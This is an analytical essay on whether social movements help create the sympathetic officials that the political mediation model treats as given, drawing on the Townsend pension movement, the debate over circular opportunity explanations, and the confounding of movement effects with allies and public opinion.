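# Can Social Movements Create the Sympathetic Officials They Need?

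## What does the theory say about sympathetic officials, and what is the objection?

A social movement is a sustained effort by ordinary people, usually through several organisations at once, to win changes they lack the power to get by routine means. Examples include labour unions, suffragists, civil rights groups and environmentalists. Sociologists first studied why movements arise, and later what they achieve, in particular whether and when they change government policy. One leading answer is the political mediation model, which the sociologist Edwin Amenta has developed with co-authors since 1992. According to the model, a movement's effect on policy depends on the political context, including whether sympathetic officials hold office, and on whether the movement's strategy fits that context. Critics object that movements often help put those officials in office.

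In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of the field, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) define political movements as actors and organisations that mobilise regular citizens for sustained political action, to correct a lack of power and change society through the state. This excludes the US Chamber of Commerce, because business owners do not lack power, and public opinion, because it may affect policy by itself. The definition includes lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches and civil disobedience, so a campaign to elect a friendly candidate also counts as movement activity, which matters later for the defence of the model.

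### What the model predicts

The model grew out of the older, looser idea of a political opportunity, which is any feature of the political environment that scholars credit with making a movement's rise or success more likely, such as a change of governing party. Almost anything can qualify, and Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, repeat a common complaint that claims about opportunity are imprecise. Kolb says more bluntly in *Protest and Opportunities* that two decades of research had established only that "some political opportunities matter sometimes", without explaining why those ones, or why only sometimes. Early researchers also assumed that whatever helped a movement to recruit would help it to win, but this is often untrue. For example, a threat to a group can bring many people to its meetings without changing officials' minds.

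Amenta and his co-authors start from the fact that presidents, legislators, administrators and judges make policy, rather than movements, and that each of them faces many pressures besides protest. A movement needs a fairly large number of committed people and a plausible set of claims, but these are rarely enough. Officials help when they think the movement could further or disrupt aims they already have, such as holding an electoral coalition together or building support for their agency's mission. To win new benefits, Amenta and colleagues write, movements "typically need help or complementary action from like-minded state actors".

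How much a movement has to do depends on who is in office. Limited or even symbolic protest is likely to be enough in a favourable context, where the governing regime supports the cause and the civil servants responsible for the issue are both professional and supportive. These officials are inclined to act anyway, so the movement mainly has to show that people care.

Without a supportive regime, or without an agency that has authority over the issue, the movement needs more assertive action. Amenta and colleagues measure assertiveness by the strength of the sanction a movement can impose, meaning how credibly it can promise officials something they value, often their job, or threaten to take it away. This replaces the usual distinction between disruptive tactics, such as sit-ins, and assimilative ones, such as lobbying. By this measure, a campaign to unseat a legislator is more assertive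 than an occupation of the legislator's office, because politicians fear the campaign far more. Where officials have no motive of their own to help, the movement has to supply one. Where the law greatly restricts a group's democratic rights, even this is extremely difficult.

The size of the goal matters as well. Getting an issue onto the agenda, or adding to an existing programme, seems to take few special conditions. A national US movement with far-reaching goals is likely to need all of these at the same time:

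- a favourable partisan context
- an issue that is already on the agenda
- strong organisation and mobilisation
- credible claims, aimed at both elites and the general public
- plausible assertive action, such as electoral campaigns that punish opponents and help friends

In support of the model, Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or movement organisations. Researchers had found a positive effect on some government outcome in 50 of the 54 cases, and in 47 of those 50 the size of the effect depended on some other factor. That factor was the partisan context in only 18 cases. In the rest it was, for example, the mix of tactics or the stage a bill had reached. The review is therefore good evidence that movements' influence depends on other factors, but much weaker evidence that it depends on friendly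 officials in particular. More than half of the cases also came from a handful of very large American movements.

### The Townsend movement

Much of this work is based on the American campaign for old-age pensions in the 1930s. Its figurehead was Francis Townsend, a physician in Long Beach, California, who lost his post with the city's health department in 1933, at 66. Under the plan that made him famous, the federal government would pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who was not working and who spent all the money within the month (Mitchell 2001, *Townsend and Roosevelt*). A 2% tax on every transaction would fund it. The pension came to $2,400 a year, more than four times national output per person in 1935, which was about $570. Townsend's organisation gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934. Congress passed the more modest Social Security Act in 1935, but the movement kept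 pressing for larger pensions.

*Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky 2005) tested the model on this movement. It compared US states in the 1930s and 1940s on Old Age Assistance, then the main form of public support for the elderly, and analysed a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. Alongside standard regressions, it used fuzzy set qualitative comparative analysis, which finds the combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome and so suits a model that makes predictions about combinations. It also controlled for public opinion, since sceptics suspect that opinion causes much of the change credited to movements. With both methods, the pension movement influenced the outcomes, and the pattern of results supported the mediation argument. Amenta's later research also supports it: the movement's influence varied greatly over the years while its message hardly changed, so the message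 cannot explain the variation.

But besides adapting to the politicians already in office, the Townsendites endorsed candidates for Congress, some of whom won. In 1934 John Steven McGroarty, a former newspaper writer and California's poet laureate, won a seat in the House of Representatives on a Townsend platform and began drafting the movement's bills. A Michigan Republican won a special election on a similar platform. In San Diego, voters recalled a state assemblyman for criticising Townsend.

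The statistical work on the movement agrees with these stories. Amenta and colleagues cite two of Amenta's earlier studies. The first, published with other co-authors in 1992, found that Townsend mobilisation improved endorsed representatives' chances of winning their elections. The second, from 2005, found that endorsed legislators significantly increased spending on old-age programmes once in office. Together, the findings suggest that the movement helped to choose some of the officials who then raised spending. But a district full of pensioners might produce both a strong Townsend club and a pro-pension congressman, so the movement's effect on elections is less certain than the wording of the first finding suggests. Even so, the case that did most to establish the model includes allies whom the movement may have helped to elect.

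### The objection, and what counts as an ally

The model takes the presence or absence of sympathetic officials as given when a movement arrives, and predicts from it what the movement can achieve. The objection is that movements campaign for such officials, recruit some from their own ranks, and may persuade others who already hold office. To the extent that they do, saying that movements win where they have allies doesn't explain how they got those allies, which is more useful for anyone running a movement to know. If allies are given, a movement should choose tactics that suit the officials it faces, but if it can create them, it may do better to spend its first years on that and postpone the policy campaign. Critics add that the explanation risks being circular, and that statistics about allies mislead when the movement helped to produce those allies, a problem called endogeneity.

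How far the objection applies depends on how a movement makes an ally. The movement can put a new, sympathetic person in office, as the Townsendites did with McGroarty (replacement), change the position of someone already in office (conversion), or get an official who already agrees to act on that agreement (activation).

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. According to the 2005 study, senators' willingness to vote for the pension bill in 1939 depended partly on the movement's electoral action. Suppose one senator had opposed the idea and gave way, while another had always liked it but kept quiet until the Townsend clubs in his state became vocal. The movement converted the first and activated the second, but both cast the same vote, so only their earlier views would distinguish the two cases.

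Some careers don't fit neatly into the categories. Sheridan Downey ran for lieutenant governor of California in 1934 alongside Upton Sinclair, the Democratic candidate for governor, who refused to endorse the Townsend Plan. Downey later announced his support for the plan and eventually became a US senator. His case counts as replacement because he was not in office when he came to support the plan, but he was persuaded before he was elected.

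Sociologists also use an older term, "inclusion", for cases in which a movement's own people gain positions in the state. In the United States this happens far more often by appointment, to a regular agency or a special commission, than by election. Amenta and colleagues warn against counting people who merely belong to the group a movement represents but did not take part in it, such as a senator who is elderly but was never a Townsendite.

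A sympathetic official, or ally, is an elected or appointed official who favours the movement's goal and is willing to act on it even if that requires some sacrifice. The official need not like the movement itself. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration put federal old-age pensions into law in 1935. Mitchell says the same administration was behind a 1936 congressional investigation of the Townsend organisation, which one historian he quotes describes as an attempt to discredit the movement and humiliate its leader. Roosevelt's officials were allies if the goal was federal support for the old, but not if it was $200 a month. Anyone who codes a political context as favourable has to make a similar choice about the goal, and that choice may change the answer.

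A champion is an ally who spends scarce time and political capital on the goal, for example by drafting bills and recruiting colleagues. McGroarty's bills make him the closest to a champion in the early Townsend story. Other officials only sign a statement, and the best example is Frank Merriam, the conservative Republican governor whom Sinclair was trying to unseat in 1934. Merriam endorsed the Townsend Plan, and Mitchell thinks the alliance may well have supplied his winning margin. The endorsement was easy to give because the plan was federal, so a governor could support it without having to pay anyone a pension. After the election Merriam pushed a resolution through the state legislature urging Congress to adopt the plan, but he recommended no change in California's own old-age assistance.

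Unlike Merriam, an ally makes sacrifices for the movement, but this difference becomes visible late. Until there is a hard vote or a budget fight, an official who means it looks much the same as one who has merely signed.

### What defenders of the model can reply

Amenta and his co-authors have a good answer to the objection, parts of which they have already published. Their model counts electoral activity as a form of assertive action and includes it by name among the conditions for far-reaching change. They also complain that other scholars wrongly treat it as tame. Amenta and Young give a reason to expect a lot of it in the United States. Winner-take-all elections make it very hard for a movement to found a lasting party of its own, so movements work through the existing parties and their politicians. On this reading, a movement that installs its own allies is following roughly the strategy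 the model prescribes for a poor context. The emphasis still differs, because the model describes electoral action mostly as a threat that changes sitting officials' calculations. That covers conversion and activation, but replacement happens only when the movement carries out the threat.

A theory can start from sympathetic officials without denying that something caused them, just as an agronomist can relate harvests to rainfall without explaining the rain. The comparison would fail if movements helped to create these officials, since crops do not make rain, and Amenta and colleagues do not deny that movements can do this. They describe the relation between movements and states as recursive, each shaping the other over time, and present this as the view of most scholars who study the subject.

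The Townsend case offers a further defence against the objection. Roosevelt and a Democratic Congress were in power before there were any Townsend clubs. No pensioners' movement had put them there, and one congressman from California did not alter the balance, so the governing regime in 1935 really was a given. The objection is stronger against claims about individual officials, where a single endorsement can decide whether a movement has someone to draft its bills. It is also stronger over longer periods. Amenta and colleagues point to the lasting ties of the labour and civil rights movements to the Democratic party, and of the Christian Right and the anti-abortion movement to the Republicans. Over decades, a movement can help shape the regime that researchers later record as its context.

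The objection that the model ignores elections therefore fails. But "favourable partisan context" and "assertive action" may not be separate conditions, since a movement's electoral work in one cycle may be part of its context in the next. To settle that, researchers would need to know how often movements change who holds office, and Amenta and colleagues concede that there was little research on the question when they wrote. Only one of the 54 cases they counted concerned a movement's effect on election results. That movement was the Ku Klux Klan, and the effect was negative, because the us-against-them message that had helped it recruit members then hampered it at the polls.

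## Is the explanation circular?

An explanation is circular when its only evidence for the cause is the effect. Someone who says that a bridge collapsed because it was weak, but knows it was weak only because it collapsed, hasn't explained the collapse. Critics have long said that explanations based on political opportunity are circular in this way, and most lists of political opportunities include friendly officials. *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper 1999) is the best-known version of this criticism. It attacks political process theory, the broad school that explains movements by their political surroundings, and names Amenta among the younger scholars who had adopted parts of it. The paper is mostly about why movements arise, whereas the mediation model is about what they achieve, so some of its criticisms apply to the model better than others.

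### Too broad or too narrow

Goodwin and Jasper attacked the thesis that movements emerge when political opportunities expand. If "opportunity" means anything that affects people's chance to act together, the thesis cannot be false, because a movement consists of people acting together, so its members must have had the chance. Goodwin and Jasper call this a tautology, a statement that is true by definition. Researchers can avoid strict tautology by listing particular opportunities, but a list that includes almost everything makes the claim trivial.

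The sociologists William Gamson and David Meyer, who used the concept themselves, had given a similar warning in 1996. They feared that opportunity was becoming a sponge that soaked up every part of a movement's environment. "Used to explain so much, it may ultimately explain nothing at all," they wrote. Goodwin and Jasper quote this passage and add that Gamson and Meyer's own definition included the very things they had complained about: institutions, culture, crises, alliances and policy shifts.

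Doug McAdam, whose 1982 book on black protest popularised the idea of a political process, proposed a list of four items instead: how open the political system is, how stable the alignments among elites are, whether the movement has elite allies, and the state's capacity and propensity for repression. This version is specific enough to be wrong, and Goodwin and Jasper argue that it often is. Other contributors to the volume in which the list appeared had to add items to explain their own cases, such as the legitimacy of the state in Eastern Europe in 1989. A study of the American movement against intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement was protesting against his policies.

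Gay liberation in the United States is harder to explain with the short list. It took off in the months after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, just after Richard Nixon took office, ending a long period of liberal Democratic dominance. McAdam himself concluded that the movement seemed to arise while opportunities were contracting.

Goodwin and Jasper argue that a broad definition of "opportunity" makes the thesis empty and a narrow one makes it wrong. The second problem does little harm to the mediation model. A few movements that arose without allies would refute a claim that allies are always necessary, but Amenta and his co-authors make predictions about combinations of conditions. Goodwin and Jasper recommend something similar when they ask scholars to study "situationally specific combinations" of causes. The first problem is more of a threat, because "favourable context" can be defined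 as broadly as "opportunity".

### Treating choices as fixed conditions

Goodwin and Jasper also accuse the school of a structural bias because its scholars describe strategy and culture as if they were structure. They define structure as whatever is fairly stable and outside a movement's control, such as a constitution or an electoral system. McAdam's item on repression, for example, merges a state's ability to use force with its decision to do so. They write that the US federal government has far more capacity for repression than a century ago but is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers.

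Goodwin and Jasper make the same complaint about culture. An opportunity affects people only through their interpretation of it, but McAdam wanted to keep the two separate. Scholars who did include culture tended to reduce it to "framing", the deliberate choice of messages that will win support. McAdam described the Christian themes in Martin Luther King's speeches as framing. Goodwin and Jasper reply that King was a Baptist minister with a doctorate in theology, and may have used those themes because he believed them.

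Applied to officials, the argument is that they choose whether to support a movement, and other people can influence that choice. A researcher who simply records "elite allies: present" leaves out the lobbying, bargaining and persuasion that may have produced the support. This is close to the main objection to the mediation model. But Goodwin and Jasper could have taken the argument further. They sort the features of a movement's environment by how long they last and by whether movements can affect them. They put shifts in elite alliances among the features that movements usually cannot affect, or can affect only marginally, and laws and court decisions among those that movements can affect. They warn that the boundaries are loose and that somebody's strategy influences nearly everything in the table. Even so, these leading critics of the theory apparently thought that movements seldom make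 their own elite allies.

### Two ways to argue in a circle

The word "circular" covers two mistakes in this debate, and they need different remedies. In one, the researcher decides what the opportunity was only after seeing who won. Goodwin and Jasper describe this mistake when they say that scholars apply the label "opportunity" to virtually anything that, in retrospect, helped a movement.

Imagine a town council of nine members that votes 5–4 for rent control after a year of marches by tenants. A researcher looks for the opportunity that let the tenants win. She finds that the majority party had split over a scandal and that the housing committee had a new chair, and she concludes that these two changes made the win possible. If the council had voted 5–4 against, she could have used the same facts to explain the defeat, by saying that a divided party could not deliver its votes and an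 inexperienced chair mishandled the bill. No vote could have counted against her theory. The split may have mattered, but she has given no reason to think so, because she used the result to decide which facts were opportunities.

The other mistake is to identify allies by the vote they are supposed to explain. A second researcher studies the same council. He decides in advance that allies are what matters, counts the five members who voted yes as allies, and reports that the bill passed because the tenants had five allies out of nine. His explanation only restates the vote count, so if he studied a hundred councils this way, he would find a perfect correlation between allied majorities and success.

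Suppose he had instead used a questionnaire that all nine members answered two years earlier, before the tenants organised. Of the four members who favoured rent control then, three (75%) later voted for the bill. Of the five who had opposed it or had no view, two (40%) voted for it. With nine people the difference could easily be luck, but this method could also have shown that early supporters were less likely to vote yes. The movement may have converted the two yes voters who were not allies at the start, which the first method hid by counting them as allies all along.

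This mistake is easy to make because the vote is often the first hard proof that an official is an ally. Researchers can avoid it by looking for an earlier sacrifice. A councillor who broke with her party over evictions three years before the campaign gave evidence of her willingness that doesn't depend on the rent control vote. Interest group ratings need care because a group may have based its score partly on the vote being explained.

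### What the defenders replied

Sidney Tarrow, whose book *Power in Movement* was one of the main targets, thought the critics had attacked a caricature. In *Paradigm Warriors*, Tarrow (1999) illustrated the danger with two deliberately bad accounts of the 1994 rebellion in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. In one, insurgents simply seize an opportunity created by divisions in the ruling party. In the other, they act out of indigenous identity and a shared story of dispossession, which doesn't explain why they rebelled in 1994, since such grievances were not new. Tarrow says that real political process theorists combine the two. Goodwin and Jasper had quoted him as saying that people join movements in response to political opportunities, but eight pages earlier he had also listed social networks, familiar forms of action and shared cultural understandings. Above all, he says, they overlooked the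 school's long interest in how challengers, opponents and third parties act on one another.

This is a fair reply to the charge that the school believes in a single cause, but it does little to answer the charge of circularity. Adding causes doesn't make them easier to measure independently, and it gives researchers more causes to choose from after the event. Tarrow clearly thinks it is bad practice to identify opportunities in hindsight. He faults his own cartoon of opportunity for being so broad that any political change could qualify afterwards, and Goodwin and Jasper cite an earlier article in which he gave the same warning. His emphasis on interaction also helps the critics in one respect, because officials who respond to challengers are partly a product of the challenge.

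Charles Tilly, the founder of much of this research, conceded more. In *Wise Quacks* (1999), he agreed that explanations in the field were incomplete, provisional and sometimes contradictory. Goodwin and Jasper had borrowed their title from his remark that real history "winds and snarls like a proliferating vine". But Tilly argued that the critics relied on a flawed model of explanation and that their remedies would make explanation harder. He also denied that the major analysts were unaware of the problems, though a scholar can know that a concept is imprecise and still produce a circular study with it.

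Ruud Koopmans joined the 1999 exchange with a reply whose title borrowed the critics' advice to do "some splitting to balance the lumping". By 2005, in *The Missing Link Between Structure and Agency*, he had moved much closer to their diagnosis. He wrote that opportunity seemed to explain either nothing, or something and also its opposite, since the same variable raised protest in some studies and lowered it in others. He thought more specific measures would fix part of this problem, and complained that American papers too often only counted Democrats in Congress or noted the president's party.

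He argued that a mechanism was still missing, and he proposed one from evolutionary biology. Movements try many tactics and demands, most of them fail, and the reactions of other actors determine which survive. Political conditions can therefore shape a movement even when activists misread them. This is a reasonable account of how context could work, but it can still rely on hindsight. The argument is circular again if the only evidence that officials favoured a tactic is that the tactic survived.

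### Changing the definition changes the answer

David Meyer, who co-wrote the sponge warning, later tested how much the choice of definition matters. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) used yearly data on the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985 to try to explain three outcomes: the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights, which they used as a measure of policy.

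They explained each outcome with two models. The "structural" model covers changes in rules and power that might help a movement whether or not activists notice them, all measured in the same year as the outcome. These include black voter registration, turnover in Congress, and whether the year fell after the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965. The "signal" model covers things that activists could read as encouragement, mostly measured in the year before. These include Supreme Court rulings, press coverage, the number of black members of Congress, and a favourable mention in the president's State of the Union address. Both models include the president's party and the Democrats' lead in the House of Representatives, so the results for these allies can be compared under different assumptions.

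| Measure of friendly government | Protests | New organisations | Civil rights spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic president, same year | More | More | More |
| Democratic president, year before | No clear effect | More | No clear effect |
| Larger Democratic lead in the House, same year | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Larger Democratic lead in the House, year before | More | No clear effect | No clear effect |

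Two researchers could reach different conclusions without either making an arithmetical mistake. One who looked only at the president's party in the same year would conclude that friendly government promotes every outcome. Another who used the previous year's House majority would conclude that it encourages protest but has no measurable effect on policy.

The spending result is the most relevant to political mediation. With a Democrat in the White House, the Commission spent about $1.25 million more a year in 1982 dollars, compared with an average of $7.8 million. Spending was also higher after 1965 and in years with more protest. Meyer and Minkoff conclude that protest, elite support and the new laws all had direct and immediate effects. That is roughly what a mediation theorist would hope to find, but the evidence is thin. It consists of only 31 yearly observations, and the Democratic presidencies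 fall into two spells, 1961–68 and 1977–80, so the effect of anything else distinctive about those years would look like an effect of the president's party. An immediate effect is also a little odd, since Congress usually votes money before an agency spends it.

The policy result at least doesn't use the outcome to identify the ally, because the president's party is defined independently of the Commission's budget. But party is a crude measure of support for civil rights. Meyer and Minkoff acknowledge that southerners who were often hostile to civil rights made up a substantial part of the Democratic majorities in Congress, and classifying members by party would count those southerners as allies. A researcher could exclude them by checking how they voted on civil rights, but would then have to make sure that those votes were not part of the outcome.

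Their other measures are less independent. They treat civil rights spending as an opportunity when they explain protest and as a result when they explain policy, and they note that black voter registration could also have served as an outcome. They also found that each additional black member of Congress was associated with a 15% fall in protest, although the usual theory predicts that opportunities encourage protest. They suggested reclassifying black representation as something the movement had achieved, after which "the story is substantially the same". The suggestion is sensible, since people who gain seats in a legislature may have less need to march, but they made it only after seeing the result.

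Meyer and Minkoff also suggested that protest follows a curve, peaking somewhere between a closed political system and an open one. In Tilly's version, as Ramos (2008) describes it, the state has to be open enough not to repress a movement but too closed to absorb its discontent. Ramos also cites research on Italy in which tactics grew more radical as opportunities closed. The idea is plausible, but unless a researcher says beforehand where the peak lies, it fits either a rise or a fall in protest.

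### Fifty cases of protest

Goodwin and Jasper's own test appears in *Contention in Context*, a book they edited. For its table, *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, specialists reviewed case histories ranging from the French peasant revolts of 1789 to the Taliban in the 1990s. They judged whether each of four factors was clearly important: growing access to the political system, divisions among elites, elite allies, and declining repression. These factors are close to McAdam's short list, so the editors could not be accused of testing an absurdly wide definition.

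Elite allies were important in 24 of the 50 cases, as were divisions among elites. Growing access mattered in eight and declining repression in seven. None of the four mattered in 19 cases. Allies were important least often in the setting that mediation theorists study most. The table classes 22 cases, all American, as fully democratic. Allies were important in only seven of these, compared with 17 of the other 28. People in a democracy may have less need of a powerful protector before they can organise.

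These figures are strong evidence that movements don't need elite allies to arise, but weak evidence about policy, because a movement that starts without sympathetic officials may still need them to pass a law. "Elite ally" is also a broader term than "sympathetic official". In the East German case, it includes Protestant churches that sheltered activists in 1989.

The scores depend on judgement as well. Jasper scored three of the cases himself and found none of the four factors important in any of them. Amenta also gave the Townsend movement four zeros, although the executive was "viewed as sympathetic", according to a note beside the case. The women's movement of the 1960s and the prostitutes' rights movement of the 1970s have nearly the same note about the government, but their analysts counted elite allies as important. All three analysts may be right, because they had to decide whether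 sympathy had helped the movement emerge, not just whether it existed, but an outsider would find that hard to check. The analysts were more careful about dates. The American movement over postpartum depression gained some elite support after it had emerged, and its analyst did not count that support as a cause.

### What a fair test requires

A test of whether allies help movements win can avoid both kinds of circularity if it meets three conditions. The researcher has to identify the allies before the campaign begins, so that knowing the result doesn't influence the choice. The evidence that they are allies has to be something other than the outcome, such as earlier votes on related bills, answers to a questionnaire, or a public break with the party. And the researcher has to state in advance what result would refute the claim. In the invented council, that result might be early supporters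 voting for rent control no more often than their colleagues. A test of political mediation also has to compare campaigns of similar strength in places with and without allies, because the model is about what protest adds in each setting.

Mediation studies that use the partisan context meet the conditions on timing and independence fairly well, since an election settles which party governs before the legislature votes on the movement's bill. It is harder to establish the support of civil servants independently of the outcome. A researcher who calls a pension agency supportive because it expanded pensions, for example, is using the outcome as evidence of its supposed cause.

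*Age for Leisure?* best shows that the model can be refuted, because the model's prediction would have failed if limited protest had worked equally well everywhere. The wider review by Amenta and colleagues is an easier test to pass, because almost any factor on which a movement's influence depended could count in the model's favour, and a researcher who looks for one will usually find it. The cases in which that factor was the partisan context are better evidence, because the category is narrower.

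Particular studies may therefore be circular, but the mediation model can be tested without circularity. The risk is greatest in claims about individual officials, such as the senators who voted on the 1939 pension bill, because a party label is a poor substitute for evidence of their earlier views. Even good evidence of those views shows only that an official was sympathetic before the campaign being studied, and an earlier campaign may have helped to create that sympathy.

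## What goes wrong in the evidence if movements help to make their allies?

If an earlier campaign helped make an official sympathetic, a researcher who treats that sympathy as a background condition will underestimate or overestimate what the movement achieved, depending on what else made the official sympathetic.

A movement can change policy directly, as when a hostile governor makes a concession to end a run of strikes. It can also work through an ally by helping to elect or persuade an official who then gets the law passed. Public opinion complicates both routes because it can drive the movement, the ally and the policy at once. For example, voters who want higher pensions may join pension clubs, elect sympathetic candidates and reward any legislator who votes for the money. Officials can also influence movements, since some encourage people to organise.

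### Working with an ally and working through one

In statistical terms, an ally is a moderator if their presence changes how much a movement achieves, and a mediator if the movement helps to produce the ally and gets results that way. Roosevelt could only be a moderator for the Townsend movement in 1935, because he was already president when it began. McGroarty was closer to a mediator.

The political mediation model has a confusing name, because most of the evidence for it concerns moderation. When Amenta and colleagues call a movement's influence "mediated", they mean only that the size of the influence depended on some other factor. This evidence is compatible with movements creating their own allies, but it does not measure how often they do.

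An ally can also be both a result of a movement and a condition for its success. Suppose that 100 cities have a tenants' movement and 100 similar cities do not. A movement raises the chance that the mayor is an ally from 20% to 50%. Under an allied mayor, rent control passes 50% of the time if there is a movement and 40% if there isn't. Under any other mayor, it passes 10% of the time either way.

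| | Allied mayors | Laws passed under them | Other mayors | Laws passed under them | All laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 cities with a movement | 50 | 25 | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| 100 cities without one | 20 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 16 |

The movement's total effect is 30% minus 16%, or 14 points. Suppose a researcher tries to set aside the influence of friendly mayors by asking what the movement would add if the share of allies stayed at its original 20%. Twenty allied mayors would pass ten laws and the other 80 would pass eight, for a total of 18. The movement then appears to add only two points. The other 12 come from the 30 extra allied mayors, each of whom raises the chance of a law from 10% to 50%.

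The exact split depends on the baseline. If the researcher held allies at 50% instead, the movement would add five points directly and nine through allies, because some laws need both a movement and an ally whom the movement created. An ordinary regression that controlled for the mayor would give the movement about three points. Controlling for the mayor means comparing cities with the same kind of mayor, but most of this movement's effect came from changing which kind a city had. The two-point figure is correct for one part of the movement's effect and misleads only when someone reads it as the whole.

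In the same table, the movement appears to work only where it has allies, which would seem to confirm the mediation model. It adds ten points to the passage rate under allied mayors and nothing under the others. Sorting the cities by the mayor they would have had without a movement reverses the pattern. The movement adds ten points in the 20 cities that would have had an ally anyway. In the other 80, it gains 30 allies and raises the passage rate by 15 points, from 10% to 25%. This assumes that new allies are as useful as old ones and that no movement causes a city to lose its ally. An organiser who knew only the first result would avoid the cities where a movement had most to gain.

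### When public opinion produces both the movement and the ally

The same table could also arise if movements created no allies. Suppose that most residents favour rent control in half of the 200 cities. Of these 100 cities, 80 have a movement and 20 don't, and 60% of each group elect an allied mayor. Of the other 100, 20 have a movement and 80 don't, and 10% of each group elect an allied mayor. Cities with a movement then have 48 + 2 = 50 allied mayors, and cities without one have 12 + 8 = 20. If each kind of mayor passes rent control as often as before, every number in the table stays the same.

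Here the movement has achieved much less. Without it, its 100 cities would still have had 50 allied mayors, who would have passed 20 laws instead of 25. Its effect in those cities is therefore five points, and crediting it with 14 would count the effect of public opinion as the movement's. In this world a researcher should control for the mayor. The same figures could come from either world, so the researcher has to find out how the cities got their mayors.

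Movements probably help to create some allied mayors but not others, so controlling for whether the mayor is an ally can introduce an error of its own, called collider bias. Among cities with allied mayors, those without a movement must have gained their ally some other way, often through a favourable public. If the same public also puts pressure on the city council, those cities will pass rent control fairly often without any movement. The comparison will then make the movement look less effective than it is, and might even make it look harmful.

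In 2002, the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton warned that a movement, interest group or party may look influential only because the researcher didn't measure public opinion. Elected officials want to keep their jobs, so they attend to what voters want. The worry is serious because US federal policy agrees with majority preferences roughly two-thirds of the time. But the studies behind that figure leave out wealthy people and organised groups, who may affect policy while often wanting the same things as the majority.

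Controlling for opinion, as *Age for Leisure?* did, is good practice if opinion came before the movement. But changing people's minds is one of movements' main aims, and to the extent that they succeed, opinion is a mediator too. Controlling for it then hides part of the movement's effect, just as controlling for allies does.

Researchers have done little to decide between these explanations. *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (Burstein 2019) analysed every test of such theories published in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. The 19 theories' predictions were consistent with the data just over half the time, and the articles rarely tested one theory against another. The review by Amenta and colleagues found far more success, but it counted as a success any case with at least one positive result, an easier standard than whether each prediction held.

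### Officials who build movements

In December 1967 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The National Organization for Women had called the protest because the Commission let employers advertise jobs under separate male and female headings. Eastwood worked for the federal government, which the caption did not mention. Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* reports that many, if not most, of the other picketers did too. Protesters and organisers worked for the Department of Justice, the Navy and the Central Intelligence Agency, among others. Some of the organisers stayed away from the protest for fear of their supervisors.

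Banaszak interviewed forty feminists who had held senior government posts between the Kennedy and Clinton administrations, and she objects to calling such people allies. An ally may help for reasons unrelated to the cause. Historians have noted, for example, that when Kennedy created a commission on the status of women, he needed women's votes, and Democrats wanted to avoid the Equal Rights Amendment, which would antagonise their labour supporters. Activists inside the state share at least some of the movement's goals, so they pass on information more freely and coordinate with less bargaining. Most importantly, a researcher who counts these activists as part of the "political opportunity" credits the context with what the movement did.

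These insiders fit the definition of a sympathetic official, since many held appointed posts and took risks for the goal. But they are also part of the movement, so a study could count the same person as both a protester and an ally. Banaszak also finds that networks inside the government helped to create movement organisations, which reverses the usual order of events.

Jo Freeman, who wrote an early book on women's liberation, gives a slightly different order of events in her review of Banaszak's book. She says that insider feminists emerged after the movement became public in 1970. Outsiders created a visible demand, and insiders then used their positions and knowledge to write laws and regulations. The two accounts are compatible if the insiders were active in the 1960s but could do much more once they had public pressure to point to. The movement would then have activated these allies,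 but a researcher who used the laws they wrote to date when they became allies would wrongly conclude that it had converted them.

Banaszak's evidence is better at showing that such people existed than at showing how much they mattered. She included only women who had been active in the movement, and Freeman notes that she found them by snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest others to interview. This method suits a hidden network, but it is more likely to reach well-connected people and includes no comparison group of officials who weren't feminists.

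*Social-Movement Insiders* used regressions to explain how comprehensive two policies were across the American states. Movement organisations were decisive for affirmative action, while activists inside government were not. The result was the opposite for comparable worth, which means equal pay for different jobs of equal value. But women's groups outside government might have recruited or encouraged the insiders who won comparable worth. If so, a regression that included both would show an effect for the insiders and none for the groups.

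Disability rights are an even clearer case of officials acting first. Pettinicchio writes in *Politics of Empowerment* that disability rights "began as an elite-driven movement". From the 1920s, a small network of legislators, administrators and charities had treated disabled people as clients who needed rehabilitation. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, some members of Congress began to put rights into law, although neither pressure groups nor constituents were demanding it. The most important example was Section 504 of the 1973 Rehabilitation Act, which banned discrimination. Few people outside the network noticed it. President Nixon vetoed the act twice because of the cost of its rehabilitation services, not because of Section 504.

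Many of these officials had personal reasons to act. Senator Bob Dole had a disability himself, and Senator Hubert Humphrey had seen injustice done to people close to him. Pettinicchio (2013) found that neither pressure from movement groups nor a change in public preferences put disability rights on the agenda. Protest grew later, when opponents threatened rights that were already in law. According to the chapter summaries of *Politics of Empowerment*, officials supplied the policies around which disability groups then mobilised ordinary disabled people. *Elites, Policy, and Social Movements* (Pettinicchio, 2017) adds that officials often encourage groups to widen a conflict beyond a narrow circle of experts, and that some officials later become movement leaders or even protesters.

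Many champions of disability rights came before the protesters. By the time Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, there were both, and someone who looked only at that point could easily assume that the protesters had won over the champions. Some credit for these allies may belong to the black civil rights movement instead, since Pettinicchio says that legislators with experience of civil rights bills saw clear parallels with disability rights. A study of one movement at a time would miss this influence.

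### Movements and governments that change each other

Policy and movements can also shape each other in turn. *Social Movements and Public Policy* (Meyer 2003) gives the example of the Vietnam War. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson sent nearly 50,000 more troops, which required more conscription. The draft gave millions of young men a personal reason to oppose the war, as well as a place to protest and a draft card to burn. Small pacifist and left-wing groups suddenly had more recruits than they could handle. The government responded to the movement by lowering the voting age to 18, introducing a draft lottery and finally ending the draft. The movement then lost many of the people who had joined out of fear for their own lives.

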